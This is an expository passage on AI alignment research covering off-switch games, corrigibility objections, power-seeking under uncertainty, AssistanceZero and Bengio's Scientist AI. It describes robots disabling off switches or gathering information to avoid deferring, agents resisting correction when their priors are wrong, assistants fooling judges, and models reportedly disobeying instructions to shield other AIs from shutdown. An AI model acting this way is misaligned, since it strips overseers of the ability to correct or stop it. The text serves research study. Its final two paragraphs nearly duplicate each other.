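A robot can find some evidence of a person's preferences before that person does anything. In Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a robot infers preferences from the state of a place when it arrives, since people have already arranged the place to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in a busy hallway, for example, suggests that someone has been walking round it. But a robot that optimised the reward it inferred this way would tend strongly to leave everything as it is. Shah therefore uses the inference as a starting belief in an assistance game, and the robot updates it as the person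 acts.

The person can also choose actions to inform the assistant. An owner who knows the robot is watching might put one book back slowly, spine outwards, even though shelving five at once would be quicker.

### The off-switch game

Reaching for the off switch is also evidence of what a person wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would leave its off switch working. Their robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the switch.

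If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, they allow the good action in 80% of cases and the bad one in 20%. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.6. The table adds a higher error rate and a second robot that estimates the chance of harm at only 1%.

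| How often the person errs | 20% chance of harm: act | 20% chance of harm: wait | 1% chance of harm: act | 1% chance of harm: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | **8** | 9.7 | **9.9** |
| 20% | 4 | **5.6** | **9.7** | 7.9 |
| 40% | **4** | 3.2 | **9.7** | 5.9 |

The first robot waits for anyone who errs less than a third of the time, while the second waits only for someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. The second robot gains just 0.2 points by waiting, even for an owner who never errs, so it would go ahead without waiting if interrupting the owner lowered the payoff by half a point.

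Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational person never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds because the person presses the off switch when the action is harmful. If the switch were triggered at random, it would carry no information about the action's value $U$, and the robot would never strictly prefer to wait.

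The researchers also considered people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows an action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $U$ is the action's value to the person and a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. For $\beta = 10$, the person allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12%, and waiting is worth about 5.4. For $\beta = 20$, the person allows the good action 62% of the time and the bad one 27%. Waiting is then worth about 3.9, slightly less than acting, so the robot acts without waiting for the person's decision.

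When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive splits into two parts:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

$C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second part is the value that would be lost if the person overruled the robot at random. The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with $\pi'(U)$, which measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's real value. The robot has little reason to wait if it has little uncertainty, or if the person's decisions depend little on what is good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

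Designers might try to make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants so that it always defers, but this would make it less useful, because it also uses its beliefs to decide which action to propose. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly describes how a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and is too inefficient to be useful.

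### A prior that leaves out the truth

These results assume that the robot's beliefs are sound. Ryan Carey objected that a designer's mistake in the prior can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In a variant of the game, the robot sees its owner reaching for the switch and can still decide whether to stop. It believes that the owner reaches for the switch 95% of the time when the action is harmful and 5% of the time, by mistake, when the action is good. As before, a good action is worth 10 and a harmful one −20.

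| Chance of harm before | Chance after one attempt | Value of carrying on | Attempts before the robot stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | −14.8 | 1 |
| 1% | 16% | 5.2 | 2 |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 10.0 | 5 |
| Zero | zero | 10 | it never stops |

The robot in the last row is working as designed. Its prior rules out the possibility that its action is harmful, so it has to interpret every attempt to switch it off as another mistake by the owner. If the action is in fact harmful, the owner needs the switch, but the robot has no reason to let the owner use it.

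Russell and others reply that designers should use priors broad enough never to rule out the truth. This helps because any probability above zero will grow if supporting evidence keeps coming. In the table, even the one-in-a-million robot yields at the fifth attempt.

But the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the robot instead suspects that its owner has one lasting misconception about the action, it learns little from a fifth attempt that it didn't learn from the first. Harm may also happen quickly but take time to become visible, in which case five attempts are too many. And a prior can cover a wide range of things people might want but still be wrong about how those wants affect their behaviour.

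*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) gives an example of that last mistake. It studies a robot that helps a person choose among several options while the person is still finding out which they like, such as the drinks in a new office machine. When the robot had a correct model of how the person was learning, its help reduced their losses for all four imperfect learning strategies tested. When it assumed that the person already knew their preferences and made only occasional errors, it treated their experiments as evidence of what they liked, and they could end up worse off than with no robot.

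### When nothing is left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI raise a more general objection, called the problem of *fully updated deference*. In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it can learn from the person's decision. As the robot learns more, it has less to gain from waiting, as the drop from a 20% to a 1% chance of harm illustrates. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has this reason to wait.

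A robot can have reasons to prevent a correction even while it is uncertain about the person's goals. As Russell noted, a robot that expects no more evidence can maximise the average of its guesses about those goals. If that average differs from what the person wants, the robot has the usual reasons to prevent a correction.

The robot might also seek evidence itself instead of waiting for the person to provide it. Suppose the owner errs 20% of the time, and the robot could learn the truth for certain by reading the owner's diary. Deferring is worth 5.6, while disabling the switch, reading the diary and then deciding is worth 8. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then choose.

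Defenders of the approach can answer that a robot which really knows what its owner wants ought to act on it, like the car with the toddler, and that the learning need not end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person may know facts about the world that the robot lacks. A robot that understands its owner's wishes perfectly could still be about to throw out a box without knowing that the cat is asleep in it. People's wishes also change, so yesterday's evidence doesn't settle what they want today.

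Both answers work for a robot whose model of people is correct. The critics want an off switch to protect against the designers getting that model wrong, and a robot with a wrong model can be just as sure that it has nothing left to learn. The off-switch theorem doesn't provide this protection, because it derives the robot's deference from the same mistaken beliefs. Broad priors narrow the problem by leaving the robot able to discover its mistake, but they don't guarantee that it will do so before it acts, or that it will read the evidence correctly.

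An older line of work does not rely on the robot's uncertainty. In 2015, Soares and others tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best agent this work produced was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent stays indifferent even after learning all it can about people's goals, but it has no reason to keep the switch working.

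### Keeping options open can mean gaining power

An assistant that expects to learn more later will keep its options open. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out exactly what it does in a simple case. The assistant begins with only a probability distribution over goals, and at some random time $t$ the person reveals the true one. Until then it learns nothing, and once it knows the goal it pursues it perfectly. They prove that the value of its behaviour before time $t$ is

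$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{i}\bar R(s_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}(s_t)\big]$$

$\bar R$ is the reward averaged over all the goals the assistant considers possible. $\mathrm{POWER}(s)$ measures how well an ideal agent could do from state $s$ onwards, on average over those goals. Turner and colleagues compare the assistant to a taxi driver with no passenger, who waits somewhere convenient for many likely trips.

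Suppose a robot finds a stack of old magazines in the hall. It assigns probability 0.7 to the owner wanting them gone and 0.3 to the owner wanting them kept, and it earns 1 point for each minute they are in the condition the owner wants. Over 100 minutes, shredding them immediately earns an expected 70 points, whatever the owner says later. Leaving them alone earns an expected 0.3 points a minute until the owner speaks at minute $t$ and 1 a minute afterwards, or $100-0.7t$ in total. So the robot does better by leaving them alone than by shredding them if it expects to hear within about 43 minutes. Putting them in a cupboard is better still, at $100-0.3t$, because they count as gone but the robot can fetch them back.

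This is the careful behaviour that designers hope for, and the theorem explains why it arises. But an agent with more money, electricity or computer access can also serve more goals, so the second term favours acquiring these just as it favours sparing the magazines. If every state has the same average reward, as when the assistant knows nothing about what people want, only the second term affects its choices and the best policy is to gain power. A prior can be broad enough to include the truth without being that uninformative, but the aim of including the truth conflicts with the aim of keeping the prior informative.

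The assistant in the theorem can't influence when the person speaks or what they reveal. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares its surroundings with people may prevent them from correcting it, and that maximising its own power may then be a bad idea.

One alternative is to train the assistant to increase the person's power instead of its own. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) does this with an objective based on *empowerment*, roughly how much influence a person's actions have over what happens later. This avoids inferring a reward function, in which even slight errors can lead to direct harm, according to the paper. Earlier methods of this kind looked only one step ahead, and this one looks further. However, a person with many options may still lack the one they want, and an assistant with no estimate of their goal can't tell.

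### An assistant that builds houses

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained an assistant together with a simulated person in a grid of objects, where only one class of object was worth collecting. The trained assistant could learn which class it was and then collect nearly all of the reward itself. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier studies had around ten possible goals or fewer. Their own game, set in a version of Minecraft, has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

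A person has a plan for a house that the assistant can't see. They build together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Every correct placement or removal earns them both 1 point, and every wrong one loses them both 1. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging out the foundations, while knowing little about the plan, but it needs to know a lot to place the final decorations.

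The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm of the kind developers use in RLHF, with a simulated person as the partner. It failed. Early in training the assistant doesn't know the plan, so most of the blocks it places are wrong, and the clearest lesson in its rewards is to build nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One network has four outputs:

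- a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house,
- a prediction of the person's next action,
- an estimate of future reward,
- a policy that proposes actions.

A tree search like AlphaZero's uses the network's predictions to simulate what would follow from each action and how much reward it would earn. Training then adjusts the policy to imitate the actions the search selects, and the predictions to match what happened. The program stores the real plan of every house used in training, so it can correct the network's predictions of the goal directly.

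On houses that the assistants had not seen, with the same simulated partner for all of them, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search when deployed | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

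An assistant trained with a simulated person is useful only if real people behave similarly. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people with recordings of five real ones. The simulated people that planned to finish the house as efficiently as possible built much faster than real people do and predicted their actions badly. Those that only imitated the recordings predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best ones combined imitation with planning, and the researchers used one of these for the rest of their tests.

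AssistanceZero outperformed two assistants modelled on current practice. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other received further training to imitate an expert human helper. These assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house and saved the simulated person about five actions out of 245. AssistanceZero built 26% and saved about 65.

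The imitation baseline corresponds only to the first stage of RLHF. The researchers ran no full RLHF comparison because people would have had to judge single moves, and it is hard to say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. The result therefore shows that solving the game beat imitation in this task, but not that it would beat a reward model.

In a study with human participants, each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human helper's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several behaviours looked like inference about a goal. For example, when the assistant had built the walls too high and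 the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. A language model would play a user with a hidden task, and the assistant would talk to it over many turns, which would give the assistant an incentive to ask clarifying questions. A second language model, given the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. In the building game the program could count correct blocks, but this judge could make mistakes. The assistant could therefore get reward by fooling the judge, though no longer by fooling the simulated user.

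### How well a person and an assistant can learn to cooperate

AssistanceZero works in practice but comes with no guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee. In its version of the game, the person has a new preference in each of $T$ rounds and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The person's actions have no agreed meaning at first, so the assistant has to learn what they mean while the person learns how the assistant responds to them.

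The measure of success is *assistance regret*, which compares what the pair earned with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight:

$$\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)})$$

For $\alpha = 1-1/e$, about 63%, their algorithms keep regret to roughly $T^{3/4}$ by having the person change strategy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly. If the two agree beforehand on a code in which a sequence of the person's actions specifies a policy for the assistant, regret falls to roughly $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, average regret after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it.

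Suppose an owner can give only five signals, and the robot has one response to each. The best robot uses the five responses that together satisfy the most of the owner's possible wishes. Choosing those responses is the maximum coverage problem. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee satisfying more than 63% as many wishes as the best robot would. This limit applies to worst cases, and an ordinary household may be much easier.

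A second impossibility result concerns preferences that respond to earlier rounds. The guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round. Suppose there are three possible preferences but only two signals, and the pair scores a point when the assistant guesses the preference. In hindsight, some fixed code would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. But because the person and the assistant choose their policies independently, an adversary who knows the history can always find a preference that they will communicate with probability at most one half. They therefore lose at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they learn. This loss is measured against the score of the best pair of policies rather than 63% of that score, but with five preferences and four signals the same argument gives a permanent loss against the lower standard too.

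This means the guarantees exclude cases like Bob's, where the system's own recommendations changed what he wanted. It doesn't prove that assistance fails whenever preferences change in response to it, because real people are not adversaries. The guarantees also require the assistant to see the true reward after every round, and the person to follow an algorithm of their own.

### From the game to the network

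The off-switch theorem describes a robot that calculates expected values from explicit beliefs about a person. AssistanceZero has such beliefs during training, in the form of predictions about the finished house, and its search uses them. But the assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search and used the policy alone. Developers could therefore release only the policy, which takes less compute to run, and the assistant would then have a trained-policy design.

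Its caution would then come only from training. The policy that removed the extra blocks may represent the person's plan and revise that representation. Or it may have learned that when a person breaks a block, similar blocks nearby usually have to go. Both explanations fit the training houses, just as running right and seeking the coin both fitted CoinRun's training levels. If someone broke a block just to get past, a policy that had learned the rule would tend to remove similar blocks nearby, while one that represented the person's plan could leave them.

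Keeping the search would let engineers read the assistant's beliefs. But those beliefs also come from a trained network, and the new houses in the tests came from the same collection as the training houses, so the results don't show whether the beliefs would be suitably uncertain for a different kind of structure. The building game also had no off switch, so training gave the assistant no reason to leave one alone. Whether it would do so depends on how its network generalises, not on the theorem.

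## Goals stated in language and predictors without goals

The building assistant had to work out the plan of a house from its partner's moves. With a language model, the owner can say, "Put the books away, but leave the jigsaw alone." The model has already learned from its pretraining text what a jigsaw is and why someone might want a half-finished one left out. In *Goals Selected from Learned Knowledge*, Seth Herd (2024) grouped designs that select a goal from what the system has already learned, instead of using rewards to instil one.

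### Keeping the goal as text

A *language agent* is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores its goal, observations and plans as ordinary text. The tidying robot's stored goal might be "Tidy the living room by six". At each step the program puts this goal into the model's prompt with a description of the room. The model writes a plan and names an action, and the program carries out the action and records the result. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that such agents are safer than agents trained by reinforcement learning, partly because people can read their goals and plans.

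The line of text governs the robot's behaviour only because the model has learned to act on instructions in its prompt. Unlike a planner with a separate utility function, a language agent has no step that compares the scores of different options and picks the highest, so the model may follow the text, misinterpret it or follow another learned pattern instead. Gopher, for example, tended to follow the pattern of its ten examples rather than the instruction in its prompt.

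Pretraining also gives models more than the concepts designers want. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio said models have disobeyed their instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a way of getting reward, and suspects the models learned this behaviour from human text, since people protect others like themselves.

### Pointing a search at a concept

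John Wentworth proposed in 2022 to "retarget the search". The proposal assumes that a trained network contains a general procedure for finding plans, an internal variable that represents the procedure's current goal, and a concept close to "what the owner wants". If engineers could locate the variable and the concept, they would write the concept into the variable, and the network would then search for plans that satisfy it.

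If this worked, the chosen goal would control the behaviour as firmly as the search does. But a network that acts from reflexes has no search to redirect. Engineers would also have to distinguish the right concept from similar ones, such as "what the owner would say she wants", which gives the same answer in most situations. And a concept that is accurate enough for understanding people may still fail, as a reward model does, when a search looks for extreme cases of it.

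Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's behaviour by suppressing its representation of the grader. This supports one part of the idea, but weakening one influence is much easier than replacing a goal.

### Written specifications

Developers also write long documents that describe how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. They can grade answers against such a document, so that training reinforces the answers that comply. They can also teach the model the text itself and reward it for working out which rules apply before it answers. Either way, the document affects behaviour through the trained weights, so the result is a trained-policy design even when the model cites the rules as it reasons.

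The model's reasoning is weak evidence that the rules determine its behaviour, because a model can produce justifications for whatever training rewarded, as the therapy chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study did.

Two experiments suggest how other training can change the effect of a written instruction. In one, by Jagadeesh and colleagues, training on beneficial traits weakened the effect of an instruction to play a bad medical adviser. Bad training could weaken the effect of a good instruction in the same way.

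In the other, the promise experiment on o3, the company's wish for honesty had little effect on a late checkpoint that expected its grader to reward finishing the task. But that checkpoint had received no safety training, and the researchers did not show it a specification, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well a released model follows its own specification.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

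Bengio traces unwanted goals to two sources: imitating people in pretraining and pursuing reward afterwards. His non-profit, LawZero, wants to avoid both with a system called the *Scientist AI*. Its central component is a network that has no goal of its own and estimates the probability that a statement is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (July 2026) give a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that such a network is unlikely to develop hidden goals.

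The network, $Q$, takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$, both in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Training pushes its answer towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that an ideal reasoner would give after starting from a prior $P_0$ and taking account of a fixed dataset $D_n$:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

The prior covers many causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, not on what effects giving them would have. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor.

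Before training, a program converts every source into statements that are true. It marks measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs as facts. It records nearly everything else as a claim somebody made, with the source and date. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a statement that this claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025, which is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating upward.

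Suppose the robot's owner writes, "I don't mind where the papers go." A model trained to imitate her would learn to produce that sentence. The Scientist AI has to explain why she wrote it, and the explanations it considers for any reported claim must include that the claim is true. Say it starts with a 50% probability that she really doesn't mind. She would write the note with probability 0.8 if she didn't mind and, out of politeness, with probability 0.4 if she did, so the probability that she doesn't mind rises to 67%. Then she takes the papers back out of a drawer, which she would do with probability 0.1 if she didn't mind and 0.7 if she did, and the probability falls to 22%. She might still write the same note tomorrow, but the predictor now estimates what she wants separately from what she would write.

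A second network, the *Explainer*, suggests which unobserved statements might be relevant, such as "she is being polite". $Q$ assigns probabilities to them, and the system can average over several sets of explanations to improve its answer.

### No reward for what an answer brings about

A predictor can acquire goals even if its only task is to be accurate. Bengio points out that a system rewarded for the accuracy of all its future predictions could earn more reward by lying now, if the lie led people to give it more computing power or made the world easier to predict.

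The Scientist AI therefore trains only on data that already exist. Its objective $J$ is zero when $Q$ matches the posterior and positive otherwise. The objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the network must not depend on the real, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. Developers may add what happened after release to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary evidence. But if they kept whichever version led to results they liked, they would be selecting for consequences.

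The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers. A trusted forecast that a candidate will win an election might persuade enough voters to make it true, and a forecast that the candidate will lose might do the same. The network answers questions of the form "if the system published this forecast, what would happen?" Separate code then chooses between the self-fulfilling forecasts, using rules that people can inspect.

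Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. In their example, a number moves up or down at random, and published forecasts affect its direction. A predictor that itself satisfied this condition could not steer the number to 5 from every starting point, because any pull towards 5 would come with an equal pull towards −5. It could steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the researchers leave open.

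### Why hidden goals should be rare

The system includes a *guardrail*, which uses the same network to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm. The guardrail withholds the answer if the rise in log-odds reaches a threshold. An answer that would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by 2.3. An answer that would raise it from 30% to 31% adds slightly more to the probability but only 0.05 to the log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the first answer and release the second.

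A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit that people have set. Bengio and colleagues group predictors into narrow bands according to their value of $J$, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior. They then prove that at any stage of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

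$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band of randomly initialised networks, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a trillion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The proof is a few lines long, and the dispute is over whether the two numbers are small.

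The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor guards a mental health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

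The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration. The figure could be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude because a neural network computes all its answers from the same weights. One mistaken rule, such as "users who say thank you are well", could produce most of the 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a thousand had that rule, the share of predictors making those errors would be about one in a thousand. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can break down if harmful errors correspond to changes to the network that barely affect $J$.

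Rarity alone would not make dangerous predictors an unlikely result of training. In a 2025 talk, Bengio gave the example of Go, where perhaps one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, so a random player would win with probability $10^{-200}$. Trained programs win regularly because training rewards them for winning. The argument therefore depends heavily on $C_{\text{bad}}$, and on the claim that nothing pushes training towards the dangerous predictors when it includes no signal about consequences. Something that training does reward could still happen to correlate with danger, as location correlated with cheese in the maze.

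Neither number can be calculated in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would disprove a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. A weaker result needs neither number, because with enough training the predictor approaches the posterior, so the system ends up safe if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. The posterior's safety is also an assumption, since many releases that are acceptable one at a time could add up to serious harm.

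The argument also requires that nobody chose the prior or the data to bring about a particular outcome, and that the network did not begin as an ordinary language model. It specifies what the data-conversion program must do but does not supply one. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on the predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, also describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

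The paper reports no experiments. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also planned to fine-tune larger existing models, which gives up the mathematical guarantee, and see whether deception falls as the fine-tuning continues. It may be hard to show that ability does not fall too, because LawZero has found that most open-weight models lose benchmark points after even a little fine-tuning of any kind. Their developers had probably trained them too closely on the benchmarks.

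### Building an agent on the predictor

Asking a predictor about actions can turn it into an agent. Bengio's example is to ask for the probability that an action will achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. A program could ask this about each available action and take the one with the highest probability. The goal then comes from the people who write the question. The user supplies the task, and Bengio says society should decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

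This is again a goal stated in language, but the sentence controls behaviour more firmly than in a language agent, because the program compares probabilities and acts on the result. The program plans with a learned utility function, which is the predictor's estimate of the probability that the sentence will come true. Like other planners, it therefore tends to pick actions whose scores are too high. Bengio proposes having the network estimate how reliable each probability is, and avoiding optimisation where it is uncertain. For example, if the robot must tidy by six, it could reject any plan whose chance of breaking something might exceed 5%.

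| Plan | Tidy by six | Chance of a breakage | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the vase and the jigsaw together | 97% | 1% | 0–30% |
| Carry them separately | **92%** | 2% | 1–4% |
| Clear only the floor | 40% | 0.1% | 0–1% |

The robot would choose the first plan if it used only the best estimates, but it chooses the second when it also uses the ranges. Like the estimates, the ranges come from a trained network, so a long enough search may find a plan for which both are wrong. Bengio expects to limit this by training a single network to propose actions and judge harm, so that the part that proposes actions never learns to exploit mistakes in the part that judges harm.

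Defining harm also becomes harder for an agent, because an agent that searches for actions which score as harmless would be optimising against the definition. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their predictor can work with an imperfect one because only the guardrail uses it. Bengio believes that similar mathematics can cover agents, but they do not attempt this in the 2026 paper, and he thinks the agent may take years.

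### Whether the predictor reports what it believes

All of this relies on the network's answers matching what it has worked out internally. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, in 2021. A network might represent that a vase is broken but, when asked, predict what a person looking at the camera image would say, even if the vase looks intact in the image. Developers can't train this away with correct answers in cases where they don't know the answers. Sceptics regard the problem as unsolved and as an obstacle to any safety argument based on honesty.

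Bengio agrees that he has not solved it. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the talk with the Go example, Bengio (2025) argued that safety needs only one-sided honesty. With enough data and computing power, he claimed, the predictor may answer "unknown" even when it has learned the answer, but it will not be confidently wrong about what can be deduced from its data. A guardrail can refuse when the predictor answers "unknown". Future harm cannot be deduced, so the guardrail instead checks whether the posterior probability of harm is below some limit, which is a mathematical fact about the prior and the data.

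The 2026 paper adds that the predictor gives its explanations in ordinary language, so people can question it about them in the same format it uses for facts. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could hold beliefs it never puts into words. To do harm with those beliefs, the network would have to give the guardrail coordinated wrong answers, and they rely on the theorem to argue that this is unlikely.

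The reply depends on the network learning what "it is true that" means. Its verified examples come mainly from mathematics, programs and scientific measurements, while the questions that matter most for safety concern people. In the verified examples, "true" and "what a careful expert would conclude" nearly always agree, so either meaning fits, just as running right and seeking the coin both fitted the training levels in CoinRun. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning because the same facts about the world explain many different people's statements, and they list this among the assumptions that need testing. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if the format failed to carry over to subjects such as psychology, the predictor would be unsure. But if the predictor had learned "what a careful expert would conclude" instead, it could also be confident in a false answer.

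When asked at the 2025 talk which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of the unobserved statements could drift. He suggested checking them against the meanings an ordinary language model gives. That would catch a predictor that used words strangely, but it could pass one that had learned what people say, because the ordinary model has learned that too.

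## Whether explicit objectives are safer than trained policies

An agent built on Bengio's predictor would have its objective stated in a question that people had written and anyone could read. Advocates of explicit-objective designs expect four benefits from keeping the objective separate. The value model controls behaviour by construction, engineers can inspect it, they can replace it without retraining everything else, and they may be able to prove that the system will stay within limits. All four hold for a planner as simple as the tidying robot's, with its three-term utility function, but they weaken as trained networks do more of the planning.

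### Controlling, inspecting and replacing a value model

A planner carries out the plan that its value model scores highest, so the value model still affects its behaviour after training ends. The CoinRun agent ignored displaced coins even though its training reward had been accurate. A planner with an accurate coin detector, an accurate world model and a thorough search would have fetched them. But a planner's critic or proposal network can learn the wrong thing from an accurate reward.

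A separate value model can also be hard to inspect. If it is learned, it may consist of several billion numbers and be just as opaque as a policy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) treats it as a serious problem that learned reward models are usually not interpretable.

Engineers can still read the planner's predictions and scores, which makes some useful tests possible. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a prediction error *decision-critical* if it changes a choice that matters for safety, such as which plan the system ranks highest. In the jigsaw example, with a weight of 10, estimating the risk of a breakage at 5% instead of the true 30% was decision-critical, because it made the robot move the jigsaw. An estimate of 25% would not be, because moving the jigsaw would score only 5.5, below the 6.0 for working around it. Engineers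 who have a world model they trust more can substitute its predictions and see whether the ranking changes. They can't do this with a trained policy, because it has no labelled prediction to replace.

Replacing the value model is easy only if no other part of the system has learned from the old one. Suppose a plan leaves the jigsaw hanging over the edge of the table, with a 20% chance that it will fall and break after the planning horizon. A critic trained when the penalty for a broken jigsaw was 5 points subtracts 1 point. If engineers raise the penalty to 60, the critic should subtract 12, but it will keep subtracting 1 until they retrain it.

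An explicit objective also has to include everything that matters. The robot's utility function covers items, minutes and the jigsaw, but not the vase. If pushing past the vase saves five minutes, the plan gains half a point, however likely the vase is to break. A policy that began as a language model has at least learned from human text that people mind about broken vases, so it may be careful around them even if nobody listed them, though designers can't rely on this.

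### Goals inside the trained parts

Byrnes thinks it is useful to keep a planner's parts separate even if each one consists of uninterpretable numbers. Engineers then know where the critic is stored, what it does and how training updates it. They can use it to score a plan before the agent acts, stop updating it while the world model keeps learning, or focus interpretability work on it. With a trained policy, they would first have to find out whether any part of the network does the critic's job.

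Byrnes replied that the separation is useful even if each part consists of uninterpretable numbers. Engineers know where the critic is stored, what it does and when it changes. They can use it to score a plan before the agent acts, stop it from learning while the world model keeps learning, or focus their interpretability work on it. With a trained policy, they would first have to find out whether any part of the network does what the critic does.

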